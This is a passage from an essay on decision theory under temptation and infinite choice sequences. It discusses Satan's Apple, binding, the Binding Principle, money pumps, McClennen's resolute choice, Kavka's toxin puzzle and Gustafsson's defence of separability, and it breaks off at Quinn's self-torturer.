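Their first thesis is therefore that, in infinite cases, rationality does not require an agent to choose each dominant option. Eve should compare whole sets of pieces and pick a finite set, although, like the owner of the wine, she will always see a better choice than the one she made.

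### One piece at a time

Now suppose Satan offers the pieces in order, faster and faster, so that he has offered them all within an hour. Eve can now settle everything in one decision only if she can bind herself. If she can, she might commit at the start to taking the first million pieces and no others. She is then in the same position as when she chose the whole set at once.

If Eve can't bind herself, what she should do depends on how she thinks each choice will affect the later ones. Suppose she is sure that taking piece 1 would lead her to take all the rest, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse all the rest. Then she should refuse it, since staying in the Garden without any apple is better than eating the whole apple and being expelled. Satan's argument doesn't apply here because it assumes that her choice about one piece doesn't affect her choices about the others.

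A belief of this kind could even leave her with nearly all the apple. Suppose she has taken a million pieces and believes that taking one more would lead her to take all the later ones, but that otherwise she will keep refusing. Refusing is then her best choice at every later offer. The belief is also consistent, because if she took another piece, she would expect to take all the later ones and would have no reason to refuse the next. Someone who has given up smoking and turns down a single cigarette may be reasoning in the same way.

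The influence has to be extremely reliable, though. In a footnote, Arntzenius and colleagues credit this point to the philosopher Jamie Dreier. Suppose that whenever Eve means to refuse a piece there is a one in ten million chance that she takes it anyway, and that these slips are independent of one another. Her chance of getting through the next N offers without a slip is

(1 − 0.0000001)^N

The probability that she never slips is about 0.37 over ten million offers and about 0.00005 over a hundred million. If the offers never end, she is certain to slip eventually. The same calculation applies after each slip, so with probability 1 she slips infinitely often and loses the Garden.

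Dreier's point applies to binding too. A vow with the same tiny, independent chance of failing at each piece would be worthless to Eve. But a vow with a single one-in-ten-million chance of failing altogether would leave her with only that chance of losing the Garden. She would also be safe if her chance of slipping started at one in ten million and halved with each offer. The expected number of slips over the whole sequence would then be 0.0000002, and with probability 1 she would slip finitely often, if at all.

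### When no choice affects any other

In the hardest version, Eve can't bind herself and is always sure that her present choice has no influence on her later ones. Arntzenius and colleagues call this the "no influence" case. Satan's table now correctly describes her situation at every piece. A sophisticated Eve predicts that she will take all the later pieces, sees that refusing this one would not save her, and takes it. She would also take it if she predicted that she would take only finitely many of them.

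Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne accept that rationality requires Eve to take every piece, even though doing so gets her expelled from the Garden. Their second thesis is that a rational agent may be led to ruin because she lacks the ability to bind herself or influence her later choices.

To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with an infinite row of advisers, each in a separate cubicle and each in charge of one piece. All of them want only what is best for her. Adviser 37 knows that his decision can't affect anyone else's, and we can even suppose that all the others have already decided. If they have taken finitely many pieces, one more does no harm, and if they have taken infinitely many, Eve might as well have piece 37 too. So he takes it, as does every other adviser. (If he thought the others were like him, refusing would give him evidence that they were refusing too, but Arntzenius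 and his co-authors don't count that as a reason to refuse.)

Adviser 37 is hard to fault, but it is less clear that Eve is like a row of strangers in cubicles, because she remembers what she planned and why. Perhaps she could just resolve at the start to take a million pieces and stop. They answer that such a plan is defeasible, meaning she remains free to drop it. When Satan offers piece 1,000,001, she has a good reason to drop the plan, because that piece would give her more apple and, given what she believes, would not affect whether she stays.

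Someone might also say that each of Eve's choices was rational but the sequence as a whole was not. Arntzenius and colleagues reject such global norms because they think the norms couldn't motivate anybody. They argue that Eve only ever decides about one piece, and a verdict on the whole sequence gives her no reason to treat that piece differently. But this argument assumes that a fact about the whole sequence can't be a reason at one of its steps. That assumption is close to separability, which McClennen denies, so the argument won't persuade anyone who already thinks that plans can give reasons.

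Arntzenius and his co-authors apply the same principle to Fred, who has to say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time. He always says "0" and wins nothing. In their view, he was irrational not to form an intention at the start to keep saying "1" if he could have done so and it would have made winning more likely. If he couldn't have formed that intention, or formed it and was unlucky, he made no irrational choice. They cite Robert Stalnaker's work as an example of the alternative view, that a sequence of choices can be irrational even if no choice in it is.

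An ordinary intention is enough for Fred because he never has a reason to abandon it. Eve always does.

### Whether the puzzle needs infinitely many choices

One might dismiss Satan's Apple because nobody can make infinitely many decisions in an hour. Philosophers call an infinite series of actions in a finite time a supertask, and an earlier puzzle by Barrett and Arntzenius had already started a debate about whether supertasks make sense in decision theory.

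*A Short Note on the Infinite Decision Puzzle* (García Fronti, 2008) gives a simplified version that works like the bank's offers of roubles to Donald. At each exchange with a bank, an agent can take the top bill from an endless stack of numbered dollar bills, or take the top three and hand back the lowest-numbered bill she holds. After ten exchanges, an agent who always takes three bills has $20, and one who always takes one has $10. After infinitely many, the agent who took single bills has the entire stack, while the other has nothing because she has handed back every bill, just as Donald burned every note.

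Two critics tried to dissolve the puzzle. Mark Machina argued that the state of affairs after the last exchange isn't well defined, and Myron Pulier argued that the infinite sum of the agent's gains isn't well defined. Barrett and Arntzenius replied in *Why the Infinite Decision Puzzle is Puzzling* (2002) that both critics had misunderstood how the puzzle works. As García Fronti explains, they trace each bill separately instead of adding up the gains, and every bill has a definite path that ends back at the bank.

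The reply seems right, and a small change to the rules supports it. If the agent handed back the highest-numbered of the three bills each time, she would hold the same number of bills after every exchange as under the original rules, but she would end up with infinitely many. So the final outcome can't be determined by the growing total, but it can be determined by what happens to each bill. Their 2002 paper also gives a version in which each extra bill adds less value than the one before, so that the total at stake is finite. García Fronti adds that the puzzle depends on being able to track individual bills, which might not be possible in a world governed by quantum mechanics.

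Satan's Apple doesn't rely on tracking anything, since Satan's rule directly determines what happens to Eve if she takes infinitely many pieces. The advisers all decide at the same time, so they don't need a supertask either, but there still have to be infinitely many of them.

Arntzenius and colleagues also describe a game with only two choices. Lottery officials have secretly fixed the values of tickets A and B, each of which is worth $1, $2, $4, $8 or some higher power of two. Whatever one ticket is worth, the other has a 3/7 chance of being worth twice as much and a 4/7 chance of being worth half as much, except that if one is worth $1 the other is worth $2. In round 1 a player learns the value of A and may pay a cent to receive the value of B minus the value of A. If A is worth $4, then B is worth on average

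3/7 × $8 + 4/7 × $2 ≈ $4.57

so she pays. Then the officials erase her memory of A's value, tell her the value of B, and let her pay a cent to receive A minus B. By the same calculation she pays again. The two differences cancel, and she has lost two cents.

She could foresee this. A player who could bind herself would commit to refusing both times and keep her two cents, but one who can't will pay in round 2 regardless of her plan. The same thing happens without any memory loss when two friends share their winnings and each learns the value of one ticket. Agreeing beforehand to refuse doesn't help them unless the agreement is binding.

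In this game, the trouble arises with finitely many choices. But the tickets' values must have no upper limit, which makes each ticket's expected value infinite, so someone who rejects every kind of infinity can still reject the game.

### Meacham's objection to the excuse

If Eve is ruined only because she can't bind herself, her ruin might seem not to count against standard decision theory. Meacham generalises this defence into what he calls the Binding Principle: if a decision theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, that result doesn't count against the theory. He says that Arntzenius and his co-authors confirmed in correspondence that this is their position.

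An agent who can bind herself, in his sense, has extra options. At any point in the tree, she can choose an act that takes her straight to the outcome of any plan she likes. Strength of will isn't enough for this. If Eve always follows standard decision theory, and it requires her to take piece 1,000,001, then she can't also carry out a plan to refuse it, however determined she is.

The principle also affects the dispute over Newcomb's problem, in which a player may take either a closed box or both that box and another containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that he would take both. Causal decision theory judges an act by what it would bring about and recommends taking both boxes, since the choice cannot change what is in the closed box. Evidential decision theory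 judges an act by what one should expect given that one performs it, and recommends taking only the closed box. Its followers usually end up richer, which they count in its favour.

Causal decision theorists answer that their rivals do worse in other cases. Arntzenius himself gives one example. The Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each one. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the gambler whether he will win it. Evidential decision theory tells him to bet on the Red Sox either way, because a winning bet on them pays $2 instead of $1 and a losing bet loses $1 instead of $2. If he follows this advice, he can expect to lose $7 over the ten games. A causal decision theorist ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and can expect to win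 $7.

But an evidential decision theorist who could bind himself would commit to backing the Yankees before he heard any predictions, so by the Binding Principle his losses don't count against his theory. The causal theorist's losses in Newcomb's problem still count, because he couldn't commit himself to anything that would change a prediction made before he was born. Meacham points out that the principle therefore strengthens the case for evidential decision theory. That is awkward for Arntzenius and his co-authors, who say in the same paper that they are causal decision theorists.

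The Binding Principle would also excuse a kind of postponement. In a story by Reed Richter, a man knows that Death is waiting for him in either Aleppo or Damascus, whichever city a reliable prediction said he would go to. He is an hour's walk from each, and jackals will eat him if he is still in the desert in five hours. As a causal decision theorist, he sets off for one city, becomes more confident that he will end up there and therefore that Death is there, and turns back towards the other. He wanders for four hours, tired and thirsty, until he has just enough time to reach the nearer city. He could have foreseen all this at the start. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and go, so according to the principle his wandering is no objection to causal decision theory.

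Meacham thinks we should reject the principle because giving an agent the power to bind herself gives her new options, which makes it a different decision problem. Eve would be fine if she could bind herself, but the question is what she should do when she can't. He notes that knowing everything would also be useful, but nobody thinks this allows a decision theory to give bad advice to agents who don't know everything.

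He does accept a weaker excuse, that a bad result doesn't count against any particular decision rule if no rule could avoid it without binding. To show that this excuse doesn't cover Eve, he constructs a rule he calls cohesive decision theory. It tells an agent to do what she would have wanted to bind herself to do, given her initial beliefs and values. Plans that take only a finite number of pieces score far better than taking them all, so the rule lets Eve stop even though she can't bind herself.

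This rule has problems of its own, as he acknowledges. He describes an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere at her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The plan "go and don't drink" scores well, so she goes to the bar if she follows the rule. The naive addict in Hammond's tree made the same mistake when he took the drug because he had a good plan for stopping.

### Money pumps

In *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014) focus more on how Eve's case affects a familiar argument about preferences than on who is to blame. Jay, the man with three job offers, has circular preferences, so someone could charge him a small fee for each switch and lead him back to the job he started with, a little poorer. Many philosophers take Jay's vulnerability to this "money pump" to show that his preferences are irrational.

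Eve's preferences are not cyclic. But suppose she starts out committed to taking the whole apple, worth −9 to her, and somebody offers to change that to piece 1 alone for a fee of 1. He then offers to add piece 2, then piece 3, and so on, each for a fee smaller than the piece's value to her. She accepts every time, and after infinitely many trades she is again committed to the whole apple and has paid all the fees.

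Bartha, Barker and Hájek attribute this trouble to "discontinuity at infinity", the same jump at the limit as with the wine. Larger finite sets of pieces are worth more to Eve, but the whole apple is far worse than any of them. They conclude that if neither binding nor a better account of how Eve deliberates can solve such cases, then money pump arguments are invalid, because an agent with nothing obviously wrong with her preferences can fall victim to one.

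Arntzenius and colleagues had reached a narrower conclusion about Dutch books, sets of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. In one example, a man tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. Bet 1 pays $3 if the first tails comes on toss 1, and loses $1 if tails never comes. Bet 2 loses $4 if the first tails comes on toss 1 and pays $9 if it comes on toss 2. Bet 3 loses $10 on toss 2 and pays $21 on toss 3, and the later bets continue the pattern. Their expected values are $1.50, 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on, all positive. Yet anyone who takes them all is sure to lose $1, because whichever bet he wins, he loses $1 more than his winnings on the next.

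They infer that a Dutch book proves nothing about an agent's rationality if it needs infinitely many bets, since liking each bet doesn't commit her to liking the whole collection. They leave open how much finite Dutch books prove. The same restriction would rule out money pump arguments that need infinitely many trades, but not the one against Jay, which needs only three. So Eve's case shows only that being open to exploitation isn't always a sign of irrationality.

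Bartha and his co-authors examine an account of deliberation in which Eve adjusts her probability of taking each piece as she works out what would be best. If she becomes nearly certain that she would take all the later pieces, refusing the present one looks better and she grows less inclined to take it. They prove that this process can settle down only when, for each piece, she is certain either that she would take it or that she would refuse it. But she calculates as if refusing a piece would avoid disaster, which is wrong in the no-influence case, because an Eve who refuses only piece 37 still has to leave.

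### Each piece and every piece

The philosopher Andrew Bacon argued in 2011 that an agent can be required to act in a certain way at each point in a sequence, considered separately, without being required to act that way at all of them together. The difference is easiest to see in a sequence with no first choice. Suppose a woman can press a button at one minute past noon, half a minute past, a third of a minute past, and so on back towards noon, and that at each of these times she ought to press if and only if she hasn't pressed before.

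She could get any particular choice right, but she can't get them all right. If she never presses, she is wrong every time. If she does press, then she was wrong not to press at the times before her first press, since she hadn't pressed before those either. If nobody can be required to do the impossible, she can't be required to get all the choices right, even though she is required to choose correctly at each point.

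Bacon's distinction blocks one step in the argument about Eve. From "rationality requires her to take piece 1", "rationality requires her to take piece 2" and so on, it doesn't follow that rationality requires her to take the whole apple. We can then deny that it requires her to leave the Garden. But unlike the woman with the button, Eve can meet all her separate requirements. If she does, she takes every piece and has to leave, whether or not rationality also required that outcome.

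Meacham's rule does better, because it would permit Eve to refuse a piece. But it doesn't require her to stop or specify when she should. Since there is no best plan, the rule has to allow any plan that comes close enough to getting the whole apple without losing the Garden. If taking 100 pieces is close enough, so is taking 101, or a million. Every piece Satan offers is part of some acceptable plan, so Eve can take them all, one by one, without ever breaking the rule. Meacham notes in a footnote that his rule makes stopping permissible, while the theories of Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen make it obligatory for an agent who has planned to stop.

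Of these replies, only one that gives authority to Eve's earlier plan implies that she must refuse a particular piece. If she planned to take a million pieces, she must refuse the next one. She then has to accept that a plan she is free to drop can give her enough reason to refuse a piece that, on its own, would do her no harm.

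## Resolute choice: keeping to a plan against present preference

Whether Eve must refuse piece 1,000,001 depends on whether her earlier plan gives her a reason to. McClennen thought plans could give such reasons. He writes in *Rethinking rational cooperation* that decision theorists should revise the standard model to include rational people's capacity to coordinate with their future selves and be guided by plans they have deliberately adopted.

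Lotito distinguishes this from sophisticated choice, in which the chooser's later preferences limit which plans she can adopt now. A resolute chooser instead adopts a plan and lets it limit what she does later. The sophisticated chooser also treats her later selves like strangers, whose moves she can predict but not coordinate, whereas a resolute chooser's selves act as if they had struck a bargain.

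### Which condition to give up

Verbeek (2007), in *Justifying Rational Choice*, sets out three conditions that McClennen thought it plausible to expect of a rational plan. One is dynamic consistency. Another is separability, which requires the agent to judge the rest of a plan at each point as if it were new. The third, coincidence of normal and extensive form, requires her to aim for the same outcome whether she settles everything in one choice or in several.

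The woman who streams a television show in her coffee break can't meet all three. If she could fix the number of episodes in a single choice, she would choose one. But after the first episode, she would choose to watch a second if she decided afresh.

| Viewer | Episodes watched | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | two | dynamic consistency |
| Sophisticated | none | same outcome in one choice or several |
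| Resolute | one | separability |

McClennen rejects separability. In Lotito's account, he starts from Hume's idea that reason consists in choosing means sufficient to one's ends. On this view, a principle is a requirement of rationality only if people who break it pursue their ends less effectively. The resolute viewer breaks separability and gets the outcome she wanted, so McClennen concludes that separability isn't a requirement.

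A resolute chooser also saves the cost of binding herself. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, McClennen (1993) complains that the standard theory allows people to treat a rule only as a "maxim" for choice, and so leaves them with a second-best outcome. The resolute viewer doesn't need a television that switches itself off, and Hey and Lotito's agent, if resolute, can gamble without paying the entrepreneur £1.

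According to Lotito, McClennen expects an agent to carry out a resolute plan if both the self who adopts it and the self who has to carry it out do better than they otherwise would. He doesn't say that people should keep every plan. The viewer meets his condition because even when she is tempted, she prefers one episode to none, and a sophisticated viewer gets none.

Sometimes more than one plan meets the condition. The woman considering a piano course never starts if she is a sophisticated chooser, yet in every year she ranks both two and three years of lessons above none. At the start she prefers two years, but in the second year she prefers three, so her selves would have to settle which plan to carry out. Lotito finds the same problem in two-player games and suggests adding an account of bargaining to the theory.

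### A date for the wine

Suppose a wine's quality in year t is 1 − (1/2)^t, and its owner plans to drink it in year 10. If she is resolute, she drinks it then because that was her plan, although she would still rather wait. She gives up less than 0.001 of quality and avoids ending up with nothing.

McClennen's condition holds here if she would otherwise wait forever. Drinking in year 10 isn't better for her than waiting one more year, but it is much better than never drinking the wine, so both the self who makes the plan and the self who keeps it gain.

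But in year 10 she could make a new plan, to drink the wine in year 20. Since she is good at keeping plans, she can trust herself to carry it out, and the wine will be better then. In year 20 she can do the same. So being able to keep a plan isn't enough to stop her from postponing forever. She also has to refuse to replace it when nothing unforeseen has happened.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines someone who faces an endless series of improving offers and decides to stop after a googolplex of them, a number far too large to write out. He doubts that she would have any reason to refuse the next offer when she got there, since she chose the number arbitrarily and would prefer to go on for another googolplex.

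One could reply that any date will be arbitrary and that she gets nothing without one. But in year 10, a plan to stop in year 20 would also get her something, if she kept it. The objection is therefore stronger against her than against the television viewer, who planned to watch one episode because that was the best plan she had.

Akerlof's parcel raises a different difficulty, because whether McClennen's condition covers the procrastinator depends on what he would do if he weren't resolute. On day 1 he most wants to send the parcel on day 2. If he resolves to do that and keeps his resolution, his total cost is 11, compared with 14 for a sophisticated agent and 39 for a naive one with a deadline on day 30. But on day 2, sending it feels like a cost of 15, while leaving it until day 5, as the sophisticated agent would, feels like 13. His day-2 self is therefore worse off under the resolution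 than under sophisticated choice, and is better off only if he would otherwise leave the parcel until the deadline, which feels like 38.

### The toxin puzzle

David Gauthier reached a similar view, which he first argued for in the case of cooperation between people. As McClennen explains in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, Gauthier concluded in *Morals by Agreement* that it can be rational to be disposed to keep to a fair cooperative scheme even when another action would maximise one's own utility.

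According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gauthier and McClennen both think that being rational means acting on the deliberative procedure, or way of deciding, that best serves one's concerns, rather than always choosing the action that best serves them. They therefore judge a procedure by its results and an act by whether the best procedure recommends it. Gauthier remained committed to maximising, and Hurley, in a review of *Rational Deliberation*, calls him an ardent defender of a maximising theory of deliberation.

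In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) describes a case that tests this view. An eccentric billionaire shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. She doesn't have to drink it to get the money, which will be in her account hours before she would drink it. She is not allowed to hire a hypnotist to implant the intention or arrange a penalty for failing to drink.

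Most people would gladly be ill for a day for $1 million. But by tomorrow afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make her ill. She can see tonight that she will have no reason to drink. If that makes her sure she won't, it is hard to see how she can intend to.

Morton (1992), reviewing *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, explains how McClennen's three kinds of chooser would fare in his variant of the story. A naive chooser will have no motive to drink once she has the reward, so her intention is in a way unreal. A sophisticated chooser may be able to pay to constrain herself, though Kavka's rules forbid this. A resolute chooser forms the intention and keeps to it. She gets $1 million and a day's illness, which is much better than getting neither.

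Gauthier and McClennen accept the consequence. She did well to adopt the plan, so rationality requires her to drink the toxin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that there is no widespread agreement with them on this. To people who find the idea of drinking it completely counter-intuitive, the result is a reason to reject their view. (The encyclopedia also suggests that superstition could do the work of resoluteness. Someone who feared a jinx if she took the money and didn't drink might form the intention quite easily.)

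Morton thinks the toxin case is too peculiar to help much, and would have preferred detailed examples of risk-taking and promise-keeping. The case also differs from the wine example. The owner gets what she wanted by drinking the wine in year 10, but the woman gains nothing by drinking the toxin, because the billionaire pays for her intention. So one can refuse to drink the toxin and still think the owner should keep to her planned date.

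### Whether the reason for a plan lasts

As Gustafsson describes Gauthier's test, someone deciding whether to carry out a plan compares following it now with the prospect she would have had if she had never adopted it. The woman with the toxin drinks it because she would rather be rich and ill than neither. By the same test, someone whose threat has failed needn't carry it out if doing so would leave her worse off than if she had never made it.

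Gustafsson, who cites Bratman on this point, replies that the test uses the wrong comparison. By the afternoon, the woman can no longer choose never to have adopted the plan, and her alternative to drinking is to be rich and healthy. The test may have given her a good reason to adopt the plan at midnight, but it gives her no reason to drink now, because drinking no longer serves any of her ends.

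McClennen and Gauthier could answer that if she reasons like this, she will foresee it and won't get the money. That is true, but it seems to be a reason to be a resolute person, and in the afternoon she has to decide whether to drink. Gauthier needs the reason for being resolute to also be a reason for drinking.

According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Practical Rationality and Preference*, Derek Parfit argues that acting on a disposition isn't always rational, even when forming or keeping it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Parfit's story about Moe, whom a robber orders to open his safe or see his children shot. Moe expects the robber to kill them all anyway, so that nobody can describe the getaway car. He takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational and reels about the room, telling the robber to go ahead and kill the children he loves. Threats are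 now useless, so the robber does best to leave before the police arrive.

It was rational for Moe to take the drug, but what he did under its influence wasn't rational. Gauthier could reply that the drug stops Moe from deliberating, while the woman with the toxin deliberates and acts on her conclusion. The reply is fair, but it doesn't show why the benefits of a way of deliberating should make each act it recommends rational. In both cases, the benefit comes from being a certain kind of person, and the act itself adds only harm.

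Verbeek makes a more general criticism, questioning whether success can justify a decision procedure at all. David Velleman had argued that it can't, because choosing a procedure for its success is itself a choice, and we would already need to know how to choose rationally to make it. Verbeek doesn't think this settles the matter, because a defender of resoluteness can reply that success is the right standard for accepting a procedure and needs no further justification. But he adds that in the toxin case, this seems close to saying that you should believe resoluteness is rational if believing it benefits you.

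Verbeek prefers to compare decision procedures with ways of forming beliefs. A belief can be rational but false, because even good methods sometimes fail. He thinks a plan can likewise be rational but fail, and that success doesn't prove the procedure behind it was rational. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, rejects the comparison. A person can sometimes see that an ill-supported belief would make her life go better. Verbeek's example is someone in Stalin's Russia who would be safer if she believed everything the party claimed. But Gauthier argues that nobody can see, at the time of acting, both that an act would make her life go better and that procedures aimed at success don't support it.

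Verbeek answers that Gauthier has compared the wrong things. The aim of belief is truth, so he argues that no one could see that she would hold more true beliefs by ignoring methods aimed at truth, because any good method would take account of what she had seen. Verbeek therefore thinks the two cases are alike, and that success is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a planning procedure is rational, though he does require a justified belief that the procedure will succeed.

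Verbeek then argues that no single procedure is right in every case. Hammond's potential addict should be sophisticated, because stopping would take more willpower than he has. But Mark, a boy in an example Verbeek borrows from Gauthier, should be naive. Mark can't stand girls and has noticed that slightly older boys go mad about them. He could avoid this by going to an all-male military boarding school, which he would hate. Or he could stay at home and resolve to keep away from girls whatever he comes to feel. Verbeek thinks he should do neither and let his preferences change.

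Mark's case is awkward for McClennen. The older Mark would presumably also rather be at home avoiding girls than at a school he hated. If a sophisticated Mark would choose boarding school, the resolution makes both selves better off. It therefore meets McClennen's condition, but keeping it would still be silly.

In Verbeek's third example, a woman should be resolute. She picks the lottery with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the difference between what she wins and the most she could have won in the same circumstances. She can take lottery B now, or go on to a choice between A and C.

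| Lottery | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Largest regret with all three | Largest regret with only A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | $2 | $10 | $8 | $8 |
| B | $10 | $5 | $1 | $9 | not available |
| C | $0 | $10 | $4 | $10 | $6 |

At the start she plans to pass up B and take A. Once B is gone, C looks better than A if she considers only what is left. But she judges her options against what she could have had, which includes B. Verbeek concludes that she should still take B into account and choose A. Her way of valuing options gives her a reason to keep the plan, so she doesn't need Gauthier's argument from success.

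### Whether a later self can keep the bargain

McClennen's condition that both selves must gain is partly an answer to the charge, which he describes in *The feasibility of resolute choice*, that people can't carry out their resolutions. The condition gives the later self an interest in the arrangement, but a limited one. By the time the television viewer has to switch off, she has already enjoyed the first episode, and she would get more of what she now wants by watching the second.

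McClennen can also say that someone who fails to keep a good plan has fallen short of full rationality. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* quotes his view that weakness of will can be a "sign of imperfect rationality". On that view, examples of broken resolutions don't show that rational people would break theirs. But this helps only if there is an independent argument that rationality requires keeping them. (Whether people do in fact act resolutely is a matter for experiments.)

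The philosopher Brian Hedden's objection would apply even to people with unlimited willpower. He holds that what is rational for someone at a time depends only on what she believes and wants at that time. He calls a person at a single moment a time-slice, and thinks that her earlier and later time-slices have no special authority over her. An earlier plan may still be useful evidence, since remembering that she made it after careful thought gives her some reason to think it a good one. But the owner of the wine already knows everything she knew when she chose year 10, so she learns nothing new from the plan.

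*On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) suggests that if we assume a certain form of rationality, we may have to split a dynamically inconsistent agent into "multiple selves".

McClennen uses the idea of a bargain to argue that separate selves can still cooperate. But two people who bargain can usually reward each other or retaliate. The viewer's later self can't do anything for the earlier one, who has already made her choice, and the earlier self can't punish the later one. Cooperation would depend on the later self's willingness to do her part after she has received her share, and Hedden thinks rationality doesn't require that willingness.

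Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, argues that the usual case for resisting temptation fails by its own standard. Its defenders judge an agent's acts by her preferences over outcomes. But when the viewer has to choose, she prefers a second episode, so switching off fails that standard. One could instead judge her acts by her more basic desires. Her tempted preference may then misrepresent what she really wants, such as to get her work done. But then she has an ordinary reason to switch off and, outside one special case, doesn't need a theory of resolute choice.

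This works well for temptation but poorly for the owner of the wine. Nothing suggests that she is mistaken about wanting better wine, or that her preference for year 11, which she had from the start, is a passing mood.

### What this means for money pumps

The money pump against Jay in the last section relied on his not looking ahead. Gustafsson presents a version that also works on a sophisticated chooser. To put it in terms of Jay's jobs, suppose Jay has the stimulating job and knows in advance that he will get the following offers:

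1. He can pay a small fee to keep his job and hear no more.
2. If he doesn't pay, he can swap it for the middling job.
3. If he declines that, he can swap it for the dull, well-paid job.

Jay reasons backwards from the third offer, where he would take the dull job because he prefers it to the stimulating one. At the second offer, he would therefore take the middling job, which he prefers to the dull one. So if he doesn't pay at the start, he will end up with the middling job. He prefers the stimulating job to the middling one, even after the fee, so he pays. But he could have kept the stimulating job without paying by declining every offer.

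A resolute Jay makes that plan and keeps to it. He still has circular preferences, but nobody can exploit them. If this is rational, the money pump no longer shows that his preferences are irrational. The same reply would apply to many other sequential arguments, including those against people who prefer known odds to unknown ones or give extra weight to certainty. This matters because Gustafsson uses money pumps to defend most of the axioms of expected utility theory.

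His arguments assume separability. To defend it, he asks how adopting a plan is supposed to make a resolute agent act differently.

Jay might carry out the plan even though he would prefer the dull job at the third offer. Gustafsson says this is irrational. The outcome descriptions are meant to include everything Jay cares about, so if he still prefers the dull job all things considered, he has no reason left to turn it down. In a footnote, Gustafsson limits this claim to cases with finitely many options. The limit matters for the wine's owner, because whatever date she chooses, she prefers another. Her preference for year 11 over year 10 can't by itself make drinking in year 10 irrational, since the same objection would rule out every date.

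If adopting the plan changes Jay's preferences so that he no longer wants the dull job, he isn't acting against his preferences. But he has escaped exploitation by giving up his circular preferences, which supports the argument that they were irrational. Gustafsson adds that changing one's preferences at the start would be an option that the original tree doesn't contain. He makes the same point about the suggestion that planning leaves Jay unable to accept later offers, since Jay would then be binding himself. In any case, people can usually still break their plans.

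Or perhaps Jay cares about keeping his plans, or about not being exploited. "Keep the stimulating job as planned" is then a different outcome from "keep the stimulating job", and he may prefer it to taking the dull job and breaking his plan. Gustafsson thinks such a preference is irrational, because merely having made a decision gives Jay no reason to stick to it, and an opportunity he has already lost is a sunk cost.

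A weaker version of resoluteness tells people to keep a plan unless they prefer to depart from it. This would not help Jay, who prefers to depart, but it could stop someone who can't rank two options from switching from one to a slightly worse version of the other. But Gustafsson doesn't see why departing from a plan in such a case would be irrational for someone who has no preference for keeping it.

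Mark Machina offered an example in which the past seems to matter. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind who gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright. The coin comes up for Abigail, and it seems rational for the mother to give her the treat. But if only the remaining options counted, the mother would face the same choice as before the toss and would have reason to toss again.

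Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so giving Abigail the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from giving it to her without one. Once we describe the outcomes fully, the past no longer has to count separately. This is convincing in the mother's case, but it means that we can't test separability until we decide what may go into the description of an outcome. Gustafsson allows fairness but excludes loyalty to a plan. He admits that this goes beyond a purely formal decision theory, which places no such limits on what a rational person may care about. Verbeek's woman with the lotteries is harder to classify. She cares about what she could have had, and we can't call that irrational without rejecting her whole way of valuing things.

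So Gustafsson has a good answer to the view that resoluteness blocks money pumps without any drawback. But McClennen disputes that separability follows from the idea of pursuing one's ends, and Gustafsson hasn't shown that it does. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, a blog post, similarly objects that the whole chain of arguments relies on separability, which an agent who doesn't revise her policy as she learns more would reject.

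Thoma takes a position between the two. She argues that rationality requires non-circular preferences only of people who want their choice dispositions to be stable over time and across situations. Others could avoid exploitation by acting against their preferences at the crucial moment or temporarily changing them.

The philosophers Lara Buchak and Rachael Briggs had a similar dispute about risk. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Buchak argues that a rational person may care about more than the average of the possible results. For a gamble that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing, her theory gives the value

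r(p) × u(x)

where r(p) is the weight the agent gives to that probability, and getting nothing has a utility of zero. Suppose r is 1 for a certainty, 0.5 for a probability of 80 per cent, 0.06 for 25 per cent and 0.045 for 20 per cent, and let each pound be worth one unit. A certain £30 is then worth 30 and an 80 per cent chance of £50 only 25. But a 25 per cent chance of £30 is worth 1.8 and a 20 per cent chance of £50 is worth 2.25. These are the preferences of Hey and Lotito's agent.

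Briggs objected in 2015 that such people can choose dominated plans. Buchak's agents may also have to consider outcomes that two options have in common, which someone who maximises expected utility can ignore to simplify the choice. Buchak replied that neither point shows such preferences to be irrational, though she granted that the objections identify real drawbacks of her theory.

Resoluteness would remove the first disadvantage, since the agent could plan to gamble and then do so. Gustafsson cites Buchak's book as a source for the version of resolute choice in which the agent follows a plan she would prefer to drop, so his objection to Jay applies to Buchak as well. If he is right, Buchak's agent can still foresee what she will do, but her attitude to risk may leave her worse off. That would leave open whether the attitude is irrational or only disadvantageous.

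Sometimes the dispute makes no practical difference, because a committed agent and her later selves would choose alike. *The Price of Relearning* (2026) identifies when this happens for agents who face unknown odds. It compares committing to a plan at the start, working backwards through the decision tree, and letting the current self decide at each point. The three methods are certain to agree whatever the rewards only if two separate conditions hold. One concerns how a single self's estimates fit together through the tree, and the other concerns how the estimates of successive selves fit with each other. An agent who meets only one condition will face some choice where it matters whether she keeps to her plan.

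## The self-torturer and the case for plans

A man can put off stopping again and again even if he has only a thousand steps to take and his preferences never change. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined such a man wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0, which is off, to 1,000. Each week he can either leave the dial alone or turn it up one setting and get $10,000. He can never turn it down.

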